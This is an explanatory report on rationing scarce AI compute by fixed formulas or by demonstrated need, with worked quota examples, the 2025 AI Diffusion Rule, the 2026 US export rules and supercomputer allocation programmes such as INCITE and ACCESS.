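# Dividing scarce AI compute among developers by fixed formula or by demonstrated need

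## What is rationed, who rations it, and how the two kinds of rule differ

AI compute allocation is the division of scarce computing capacity among the companies, laboratories and countries that want to train and run AI systems. Chip makers and cloud companies already do it, because in late 2026 customers want more AI chips than these companies can deliver. Governments would also have to do it if a law or treaty capped the total. Whoever divides the supply can set each developer's share by a formula rule, which uses a few countable facts such as population, company size or past use, or by a need-based rule, which uses evidence of what the developer would do with the compute. Some proposals count a developer's ability to make AI safer as part of that evidence.

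### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, which are specialised processors installed by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its chips GPUs (graphics processing units). Its H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and its B200 and B300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation.

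Policymakers are interested in compute because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate it more easily than data or algorithms: large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to provide chips, chips are easy to count, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of production. A government could use this control to see who is building what, to enforce prohibitions, or to steer compute towards some developers and projects and away from others, which the paper calls "allocation". Its nineteen authors disagree about which of their options they would want, and they note that many economists object to allocation because they think a government that wants to help someone should give them money and let them choose what to buy. That objection is weaker when supply cannot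 grow quickly, because a developer given extra money can then get more chips only by outbidding someone else.

AI chips differ in capacity, so their total is usually given in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100 chip. A newer chip counts as several units, and the number depends on the work it is doing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 when measured by peak arithmetic speed, but 4.6-fold when measured by ability to run AI agents, systems that work through long tasks in many steps. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, attributes most of the gap to Blackwell chips, which supply about half of the peak speed and about 73 percent of the agent capacity. The agent figure is calculated rather than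 measured, and in a check with one real model a Blackwell system delivered about half of what Epoch AI's method predicted.

Choosing an exchange rate between chips therefore already allocates compute. If a quota (the maximum compute that one developer or country may have in a period) is measured by peak speed, it favours owners of Blackwell chips, who can run more agents per unit of quota.

### The shortage of late 2026

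Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects this year, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors that the company cannot meet all the demand in 2026 and that he expects the same in 2027. IRIB News' *کمبود ظرفیت پردازشی؛ توسعه هوش مصنوعی کند میشود؟* reports his remarks second-hand.

Several things limit the supply of compute. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) pointed to memory and to packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working unit. Finished chips also need electricity and a building. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reported that Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a Group of 20 event in September that power and labour were in very short supply. In upstate New York, the company building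 one of Anthropic's data centres had to compete for electricians with the owners of a football stadium. Regulation and political opposition also slow construction, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, and some suppliers announce capacity they later cancel or shrink.

Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the frontier. Anthropic alone has committed $895.4 billion to computing and chip deals through 2045. If spending cannot add much supply within a year or so, any extra compute one developer gets in that period comes largely from what others would have had.

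Rents show the pressure, though imperfectly. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract has risen 60 percent in a year, according to the consultancy SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times. In Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*, an executive at an Indian cloud provider put the increase on renewals at 50 to 70 percent. One would expect the H100, a 2022 chip, to lose value as better ones arrive. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that on 7 September an hour's rental on Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity, cost $3.28 for an H100, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200. In mid-October completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The latest reading, for 28 November, was $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the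 B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Those figures come from different measures, so the apparent jump in B200 rents since September is only a rough guide. News accounts that draw on the same Ornn data also disagree. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents have risen 160 percent since January and H100 rents 35 percent, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143 and 54 percent, after a fall in the first quarter. S&P Global Energy, a price-reporting business, has just launched daily rental prices for the United States, saying that differences in chip, provider and contract make prices hard to compare.

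Waiting times depend heavily on how much a buyer wants. In October SMM, a Chinese market-information service, reported that a tenant had taken a batch of 128 H200 units with delivery in about 20 days, and that a batch of 256 from the same channel had also been taken. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic, a much larger buyer, links its current revenue in the filing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. Small buyers can also fail because they cannot find a suitable contract, as happened last year to a start-up that needed 120 GPUs for two months.

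The volume of orders in the queue probably overstates the size of the shortage. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups may have overcommitted (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*), and Hindustan Times describes companies that sign for more capacity than they need because they cannot be sure of getting it later. This resembles order inflation, in which buyers ask for more than they need because they expect the supplier to cut their requests. The rise in rents still makes it hard to doubt that a shortage exists.

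### Who rations

Price does much of the rationing today, but sellers also choose among customers who are willing to pay. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. If the report is right, this is a simple formula rule, a fixed share that depends on one fact about the customer. Nvidia also makes commitments to neoclouds, younger companies that buy GPUs to rent them out, but these apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and running capacity, according to the analyst Nick Patience. That is closer to a need-based rule, since the neocloud has to show that it is ready.

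Cloud companies choose customers by creditworthiness. They now commonly require multi-year contracts, with up to 30 percent of the cost paid upfront, and sometimes a guarantor. They also have a stake in who gets capacity, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its filing that they could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) links Anthropic's difficulty getting enough capacity from the three companies to their growing view of it as a competitor. Meta, which has its own chips, debated whether to supply Anthropic and decided against it for now.

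Governments ration AI chips across borders through export licences and limits, and buyers who are shut out pay more. A rack of B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Some governments also give researchers at home time on public computing systems, as the United States does through its National AI Research Resource.

Managers inside companies also ration compute, dividing what the company has already secured. Google has a formal process for this, which its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides in favour of projects he thinks important. Noam Shazeer, a researcher whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, left for OpenAI shortly after telling one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute. Anthropic treats compute as one pool for all its work, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as quoted by Tom's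 Hardware, and does not disclose how it decides the split. In the first half of 2026, it spent at most 27 percent of its compute bill on external inference (running finished models for outside customers). Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month.

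A body that enforces a cap would be a new kind of rationer. Sastry and colleagues describe two versions. A legal limit on how many AI chips the industry may make each year would slow everyone down, but it would leave the choice of recipients to the market, and the higher price would hurt those who already struggle to pay. A "compute reserve" would have more discretion. It would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then resell them or lease time on them, and it could turn away buyers it had not vetted. In their illustration, the reserve reviews progress every six months, fills half of each order and holds back the rest. It could also publish safety measures that developers and governments must meet before it releases more. Those measures would determine how much it releases in total, but the illustration does not give a safer developer a larger share than its rivals.

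No government appears to divide compute among frontier developers by their safety-relevant capability. Sastry and colleagues' main examples of current allocation are public supercomputers, which typically serve researchers who could not afford market rates. Arguments for or against rationing by safety therefore have to rest on theory, proposals and experience with other goods.

### Formula rules and need-based rules

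A formula rule sets quotas from a few countable facts, without judging the merit of each claim. It might give every developer the same amount, or base quotas on population or company size. It might also base them on what each party already has or used in the past, which is called grandfathering. Anyone with the underlying figures can check the result.

Under a need-based rule, quotas depend on evidence of what each claimant would do with its share, so somebody has to collect and judge that evidence. The first difficulty is that "need" can mean at least three things.

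Need can mean how much compute a developer is able to use. Chips are useless without power, buildings and, as Sastry and colleagues point out, people with the skill to run them. Developers often do not know this amount themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a "cone of uncertainty" around future requirements. The head of the start-up Instinct has wondered aloud whether to buy enough compute now for 100 million users, which could put the company out of business if they never come.

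Need can also mean how valuable the use is. A developer may be able to fill every chip it gets with work that matters little. Disputes within Google suggest that value is hard to judge. Demis Hassabis, who until recently ran its AI laboratory, has complained that long-term research gets too little compute. He and his opponents disagreed even though they worked for the same company and could see much of the same information. An outside agency would know less and would be comparing rival companies.

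For AI policy, the most important meaning of "need" is how much safety the compute would add. The evidence for it is safety-relevant capability, a developer's demonstrated ability to test, secure and control its systems, or to do research that makes AI safer. The argument for rewarding this capability comes from differential technological development, the idea that society can lower the risk from new technologies by developing the risk-reducing ones sooner. There may also be a "safety tax". If a safe system costs much more to build than an accident-prone one, a careful developer needs more compute than a careless one to reach the same point.

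Safety-relevant capability belongs to a developer and is distinct from a model's dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. A company can build a model that is very good at cyberattacks and be poor at containing it. An agency that confused the two would give the most compute to whoever had built the most dangerous system. Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper, that AlphaFold 2, a specialised model, beat human experts at predicting protein structures with about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. Quotas on large clusters would do little about a harmful model trained with so little compute.

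### What would make one rule better than another

A rule with a safety purpose should be judged by how much risk it removes compared with the alternatives. The share of capacity that developers use also matters, because idle chips help nobody unless the aim is to slow AI down.

Fairness is harder to define, since it could mean an equal share for each company, an equal share for each person or respect for past investment. It can also conflict with safety. Sastry and colleagues observe that sending compute to states with a strong capacity to prevent misuse would tend to leave out poorer countries, which already have few data centres.

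Need-based rules will usually take more money and time to administer than formulas. They require reviewers, and developers must reveal plans that competitors would like to see. A rule should also be hard to game. If a reserve fills every order to 50 percent, a developer that wants 60 units will learn to order 120. A rule should also resist favouritism. Heim and colleagues warn that central control of compute encourages companies to capture their regulator and gives officials opportunities for corruption. Discretion makes this easier, but a formula only partly prevents it, because somebody has to choose the formula, and companies that already own many chips will prefer one based on past use.

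To illustrate these tests, suppose that 100,000 H100-equivalents are available for the coming year and three developers want them. Developer A can use 60,000, B can use 50,000 and C can use 20,000. A already owns 70 percent of existing chips, B 20 percent and C 10 percent.

| Developer | New compute it can use (thousand H100-equivalents) | Share of existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70% |
| B | 50 | 20% |
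| C | 20 | 10% |

Together the three developers can use 130 thousand chips, so any rule will leave at least 30 thousand of that demand unmet. Because demand is high enough to use every chip, any idle capacity results from how the rule divides the supply. The rationer can check fairly easily who owns the existing chips, but it has to rely on the developers' requests to learn how many each can use (60, 50 and 20 thousand), and they have reason to inflate those requests. These figures also don't show which developer would do most for safety. C might have the best safety team and the fewest chips, or A might need its large holdings to test its own models properly, and an agency that wanted to allocate on those grounds would have to investigate.

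## Formulas based on equal shares, population, size or past use

The simplest formula gives every developer the same amount. If S is the supply and n is the number of developers, each developer i gets a quota qᵢ of

qᵢ = S / n

In the example with developers A, B and C, S is 100 thousand H100-equivalents and n is 3, so each gets 33.3 thousand.

Most other formulas are proportional. The rationer chooses something to count, such as chips or employees. If developer i has xᵢ of it and all the developers together have X, then

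qᵢ = S × xᵢ / X

Dividing the new chips in proportion to existing ones gives A 70 thousand, B 20 thousand and C 10 thousand, because they hold 70, 20 and 10 percent of the current stock. To apply the formula to size and past use, suppose that A has 5,000 employees, B 3,000 and C 2,000, and that last year A kept 60 percent of its chips busy while B and C kept 90 percent of theirs busy. For every 100 existing chips, A was then running 42, B 18 and C 9, for a total of 69. A's share by past use is therefore 42/69, or about 61 percent.

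| What the rationer counts | Quota for A (thousand) | Quota for B (thousand) | Quota for C (thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (equal shares) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Employees | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Existing chips | 70.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Chips kept busy last year | 60.9 | 26.1 | 13.0 |

C's quota under the most generous formula is more than triple its quota under the least generous one, although nothing about C has changed, so the allocation depends mostly on what the formula counts.

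### Whom each formula favours

Equal shares require almost no information and leave officials little room to favour friends. They make most sense when nobody can tell which developer would use the compute best. They favour small developers and newcomers, and in the example they give C more than the 20 thousand it can use. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a developer. A start-up with ten people would get as much as Google, and a large company could split itself in two to get two shares.

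A formula based on size avoids that absurdity, and company accounts already contain the figures. But size is a poor guide to how much compute a developer can use. An employee count would give Amazon a huge quota because of its warehouse workers, and Anthropic a tiny one. Revenue is a better measure, but it favours companies that already sell a lot over those that mainly do research.

The best argument for grandfathering by existing chips is that companies built data centres and signed long contracts on the assumption that they could keep using their chips. These companies also have the power and buildings that new chips need. Large companies would probably resist a cap less if it preserved their position. However, the formula favours A and rewards whoever bought fastest. A developer that had held back because it thought the race was dangerous would be stuck with a small share.

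A formula based on past use has a similar bias, but it excludes chips that sat idle, so A does worse than under a formula based on existing chips. It also handles rented compute better, since counting owned chips would credit Amazon, Google and Microsoft with the compute they supply to Anthropic. The rationer has to choose a reference period. A recent one gives developers a reason to run pointless work to increase their recorded use, while an old one quickly goes out of date.

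The effect of a formula also depends on whether it covers only new chips or all chips. Suppose the three developers already own 100 thousand chips between them. Dividing the new supply equally would lower A's share of the total from 70 percent to about 52 percent and raise C's from 10 percent to about 22 percent. Dividing all 200 thousand chips equally would give each developer 66.7 thousand, and A would have to give up 3.3 thousand that it already owns. Grandfathering the new supply would leave everyone's share of the total unchanged.

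### Population, and the dispute between the United States and China

Population works as a basis for dividing compute among countries because a government can claim a share on behalf of its people. An international scheme has already shared out vaccines partly by population. A company has no equivalent population. Its customers may live anywhere, and counting them would turn the formula into a measure of market share. A treaty could still use population to set national quotas and let each government divide its quota among companies by some other rule.

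China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million, so dividing compute equally per person would give China about 80 percent of their combined total. If that total were 100,000 H100-equivalents, China would get about 80,000 and the United States about 20,000.

A formula based on existing stock would heavily favour the United States. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in November 2026 that Chinese developers rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in large overseas clusters, and that this is a third of the compute they can use to train the most advanced models, which implies a total of about 3.6 million. Anthropic, one of several large American developers, was using the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's model is rough, but the imbalance is so large that errors in the model matter little here.

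Neither baseline is an obvious compromise between the two governments. Under a per-head formula, the United States would give up most of its lead, and it would have to switch machines off if the cap covered existing chips. China would object that a formula based on stock makes permanent the effect of American export controls, which have limited its purchases of advanced chips since October 2022. The two sides might swap arguments if the treaty also capped robots, as one recent proposal would, because China has the larger stock of robots.

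An even split between the two countries is simpler than either alternative. But the United States would still lose much of its lead, and India and the European Union would get nothing and might ask why they had been left out. So negotiators would probably have to bargain over a number and find a formula to justify it afterwards.

They would also have to agree on which country each chip counts toward. Of the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents, most count as Malaysian by location, but all count as Chinese by user, and the owner may come from a third country. A treaty that counted only chips on Chinese soil would leave out all 1.2 million.

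### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published national quotas for American AI chips. They were part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS wanted to keep the largest training clusters, and the models trained on them, in places where theft or diversion to China was unlikely, not to share out a fixed supply. But like any rationer, it had to decide how much each country and company could have.

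BIS sorted countries into three groups. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) compared them to first class, coach and no ticket. The first group was the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS kept its strict existing controls on the last group, which was made up of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The middle group was every other country, including India and Iceland.

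Each country in the middle group got the same cap, 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 through 2027 combined. TPP is a regulatory measure of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* estimates an H100's TPP at 15,832, so the cap was about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A government could as much as double its cap by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

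This was an equal-shares formula for countries rather than developers, regardless of population. Iceland's cap would have allowed about one H100 for every eight people and India's about one for every 29,000. Equal caps make more sense as a security measure than as a way of sharing benefits, because a cluster large enough to train a dangerous model is equally dangerous in a small country.

The cap was the default, but BIS provided two ways to import more. Under one, each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards the country's cap, so these orders would not have used any of it up. About 30 buyers each importing the full exempt amount could have brought in as much in one year as the cap allowed in three.

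The larger exception was for data-centre operators that could show strong security. They could apply to become "validated end users", and chips sent to validated operators did not count against the country cap. Several government departments would review each application. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists some of the requirements: secure ownership, supply chains and staff, AI-specific cybersecurity measures, and compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding American standard for government cloud services.

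What an operator could then install depended on where it was based:

- An operator from any country outside the embargoed group could get national status. Its allowance in each country where it qualified started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose to 5,064 million (about 320,000) in 2027. Several operators in one country could each have this much.
- An operator from the first group could get universal status, which covered data centres in most of the world. It could place up to 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the first group, and up to 7 percent in any single country there. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

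This was allocation by demonstrated ability, and it is the closest any government has come to writing allocation by safety-relevant capability into law for AI chips. It covered only part of that capability, since operators had to show that they could protect chips and models from theft and misuse but not that they could test or control the models. It was also pass or fail, so far exceeding the standards earned an operator no extra chips, and a formula set the limits for those that passed. For universal status the formula was a form of grandfathering: a company with 2 million H100-equivalents could put 140,000 in one middle-group country, while a company with 200,000 could put only 14,000 there.

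Suppose A, B and C are all based in one middle-group country with no advanced chips installed. The rule does not divide the cap among companies. BIS would presume approval for each licence until the cap was full and refuse licences after that, so if A applied first, it could take all 50 thousand chips. B and C could still import about 1,700 each a year. If C then proved that it qualified for national status, it could install all of the 20 thousand chips it can use. BIS limited A's ability to ask for more than it needed by requiring a firm purchase order with every application and generally issuing licences for only a year.

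### Criticism, defence and withdrawal

Technology companies campaigned against the rule before BIS had published it. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that caps would reduce American companies' sales and help Chinese chip makers replace them. Nvidia and Oracle raised similar concerns. Transformer found this unconvincing because Chinese chips were much worse and China could not make enough even for itself. According to the researcher Konstantin Pilz, none of the 50 leading AI clusters used Chinese chips. That was a reasonable reply in January 2025, but it depended on China's chip industry staying weak, and three years of caps would have given foreign buyers a reason to help strengthen it. Transformer accepted another complaint, that complying with FedRAMP High would be expensive, but suggested the expense might be worthwhile if AI models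 became valuable enough to steal.

The government argued that the caps would rarely constrain anyone trustworthy. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that validated operators could expand quickly, and that universal status would probably let a company place hundreds of thousands of chips abroad while frontier training stayed at home. BIS also said it wanted the country caps to push operators to meet the security standards. On this view, a low cap is useful partly because companies dislike it. The argument holds only if a competent operator can pass the review at reasonable cost and in reasonable time, which was never tested.

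On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The decision followed complaints from the technology industry and other countries, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025). BIS left the rule in the regulations for another 18 months but did not enforce it. The withdrawal suggests that equal national caps are unpopular with those who fall under them, but it provides no evidence on whether the security route would have worked.

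### How a fixed number goes out of date

BIS kept the country cap flat until the end of 2027 but raised the allowance for national validated operators every quarter until the start of 2027. It did so because it expected the largest training clusters to keep growing and wanted these operators to stay about 12 months behind them. The rising allowance shows how quickly BIS expected the flat cap to become small relative to those clusters.

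| Date | Country cap (H100-equivalents) | Allowance of one national operator (H100-equivalents) | Cap as a percentage of the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 125% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 50,000 | 270,000 | 18% |
| 2027 | 50,000 | 320,000 | 16% |

A country that relied on the default cap would have started with more compute than a single validated operator could install, but ended with less than a sixth as much as that operator. Better chips would not have helped it keep up in peak speed, because a chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would have used up twice as much of the cap.

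A fixed TPP cap can also become too generous, because TPP leaves out other improvements in chips. Epoch AI's growth estimates imply that each unit of peak speed could run about 1.8 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier. A country could therefore do more without exceeding its cap by replacing old chips with new ones of the same total TPP. Better algorithms also let a country do more within the same cap.

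Which of these matters more depends on the purpose of the cap. A cap meant to let countries follow the frontier at a safe distance has to rise with the frontier, while one meant to prevent anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability may have to fall as chips and algorithms improve. BIS intended to review the allocations every year for the period after 2027, which would have restored much of the discretion that a formula is supposed to remove.

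### The American rules of 2026

The next US quotas apply to China and rely more on case-by-case judgement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau, where BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such exports. The policy covers chips that fall below both 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. The bandwidth limit partly answers the objection that peak speed alone is a poor measure.

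The volume condition limits the TPP of each product exported to China and Macau to 50 percent of the TPP shipped to US customers for domestic use since the product went on sale. If American customers have received 1 million units, China and Macau can receive up to 500,000, or a third of the combined total. BIS does not need to forecast anything, because the quota rises with American sales. But the quota stops rising once American customers move to newer chips, even if Chinese demand for the old ones is still growing.

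An exporter that meets the formula must also show that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. Read strictly, this requirement could block most exports during a shortage, although BIS allows for normal lead times. The buyer must have procedures to keep out military and other prohibited users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Even when these conditions are met, BIS decides each application case by case, so the 50 percent figure is a ceiling that China is not entitled to reach.

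These conditions applied to chips shipped to China, and Chinese companies could still rent chips elsewhere. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule to close that gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre abroad that gives a company based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is roughly 760 H100s, or about 380 chips with twice the H100's TPP. The threshold applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading chips over several buildings. Access through intermediaries also counts.

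Under the country caps of 2025, BIS would refuse applications once a country reached its limit, whereas above the threshold of 12 million TPP it will review them case by case. ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for the decision. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers based in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country groups and the programme for validated data centres, so the security route has ended along with the caps.

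The new rule could matter a great deal if BIS enforces it. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops puts China's frontier compute a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. But the rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the rented compute, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A generous reading of the exemption could exclude much of that capacity from the rule. The rule also does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

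BIS has also moved from numerical criteria to lists of approved entities elsewhere. For some less powerful AI chips going to the United Arab Emirates, it waives the licence requirement only if the buyer and all the users are on such a list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*.

Operators that already rent computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). They have little evidence of whether they will get one. ByteDance and Alibaba had earlier applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as many as in all the large clusters that Chinese developers rent abroad. BIS returned every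 application without a decision.

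## Applications, reviews and contests for scarce compute

BIS now has to judge many applications to export chips case by case, and it has published little guidance on how it will decide. Managers of public supercomputers have made similar judgements for decades, and they publish their criteria, deadlines and results. Their programmes probably provide the fullest record of need-based compute allocation, although most applicants are scientists rather than companies competing to build the most capable AI.

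### One application for supercomputer time

The US Department of Energy gives out up to 60 percent of the time on two of its fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, through its INCITE programme (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). A University of Michigan project that is building AI models for materials science received 1 million node-hours on Aurora for 2026, according to INCITE (2025). A node-hour is one hour's use of one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

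A team that wants this much time has to write a long, specific application. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* allows 15 pages for the main text, typically about four on why the research matters, six on its goals and five on how the team will use the machine. A separate table lists the node-hours each milestone needs, so reviewers can check whether the total is reasonable. The team also has to show how well its own software runs, using measurements from work similar to what it proposes. Teams without such measurements can apply for a small amount of time to make them.

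INCITE has panels of international experts, one for each discipline, review the science, the team's qualifications and the size of the request. Staff at the computing centres separately assess whether the team is ready to use the machine. Managers from the centres then choose the winners, mainly from the panels' rankings, with the most weight given to potential impact. Different people therefore judge how valuable the work would be and how much compute the team can use, which seems sensible because an expert on materials may know little about running software on thousands of nodes. INCITE does not list the safety of the resulting AI models among its criteria.

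Researchers submitted 143 proposals to INCITE for 2026 and requested more than 141 million node-hours, an average of almost 1 million each, according to the Oak Ridge computing centre (OLCF, 2025). INCITE made awards to 75 projects, which suggests a success rate of about 52 percent. The rate for new applicants may be lower if some of the 75 were continuing from earlier rounds. The ten awards that INCITE highlighted range from 210,000 to 1.5 million node-hours and total about 10.1 million.

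INCITE's review takes four months, and winners wait more than six months after the application deadline to start work. For the 2027 round, applications closed on 15 June 2026, INCITE planned to announce decisions in November, and winners can begin computing in January. That wait is tolerable for a scientific project that will run for one to three years, but frontier AI moves faster, and a developer that applied in June could find by January that it had asked for the wrong amount.

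Winners report on their progress, typically every quarter, and answer an annual survey. A team with a multi-year award must also show each year that it met its milestones and is on track for the next ones. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* lets the centre at Argonne take back part of an award if the team has used too little of it by set dates.

### Lighter review for smaller requests

Requiring a 15-page application from everyone would be wasteful. ACCESS, which gives researchers time on computing systems funded largely by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), has four tiers, with longer applications for larger requests. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines government machines with donations from companies, also has a quick route for small requests.

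| Type of request | What the applicant writes | Usual wait after applying |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | An abstract | Up to two weeks |
| ACCESS Discover | One page | Up to two weeks |
| ACCESS Accelerate | Three to five pages | Up to two weeks |
| ACCESS Maximize | Ten pages | About two months from the deadline, with two rounds a year |
| NAIRR pilot, start-up | A short description | Up to two weeks |
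| NAIRR pilot, full-scale | Three pages | Up to three months in 2024 |
| INCITE | 15 pages and supporting documents | About five months from the deadline |

ACCESS approves most requests in under 24 hours (NJEdge, 2026), which suggests that reviewers of small requests check little more than whether the applicant is eligible and has picked a suitable machine. The NAIRR start-up route appears in Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributed the three-month wait for full-scale requests to the volume of applications.

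In the three smaller tiers, ACCESS releases up to half of the tier's limit at the start and the rest after the researcher submits a progress report of no more than three pages. The compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues imagined would also hold back half of each order. This takes ACCESS little work because the amounts are small and the reports are short, but checking what a frontier developer had done with 20,000 chips would take much more.

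Public programmes are also much smaller than their headline capacity suggests. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, put the NAIRR pilot's capacity at roughly 5,000 H100s and consider that too little for American researchers. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, gives the same capacity for all the machines involved, 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. But it estimates that AI projects were allocated only about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Running flat out, the machines would need

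3.2 × 10²⁴ / (3.77 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 849,000 seconds

to do that much work, or about ten days. This is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million hours on an H100.

### How ACCESS divides a shortage

For the largest requests, a committee of volunteer experts recommends an amount for each project without considering how much compute is available. If the recommendations considerably exceed the supply, ACCESS staff and the computing centres apply a formula that cuts large allocations more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF grants. Reviewers therefore assess each request but don't have to decide whether, for example, a climate project should lose more time than a protein project.

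Suppose a committee accepted in full the requests of developers A, B and C for 60, 50 and 20 thousand chips, with 100 thousand available. The formula then has to remove 30 thousand. The simplest method cuts every request by the same percentage. One way to cut large requests more is to make the cut proportional to the square of the request. If developer i's accepted request is xᵢ, its quota is

qᵢ = xᵢ − k × xᵢ²

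where k is set so that the quotas add up to the supply. With the requests in thousands, k is 30/6,500, or about 0.0046.

| Developer | Accepted request (thousand) | Quota with equal percentage cuts (thousand) | Quota with larger cuts for larger requests (thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 46.2 | 43.4 |
| B | 50 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| C | 20 | 15.4 | 18.2 |

The second method protects C, but it gives A a reason to split itself in two. If A submitted two requests for 30 thousand each, its combined quota would rise from 43.4 to 48.5 thousand. ACCESS limits this by generally allowing one project per research grant and by requiring close collaborators to apply together. An agency dealing with companies would need a similar rule for subsidiaries. Both methods also give developers a reason to inflate their requests, so the result depends on how well the committee detects this.

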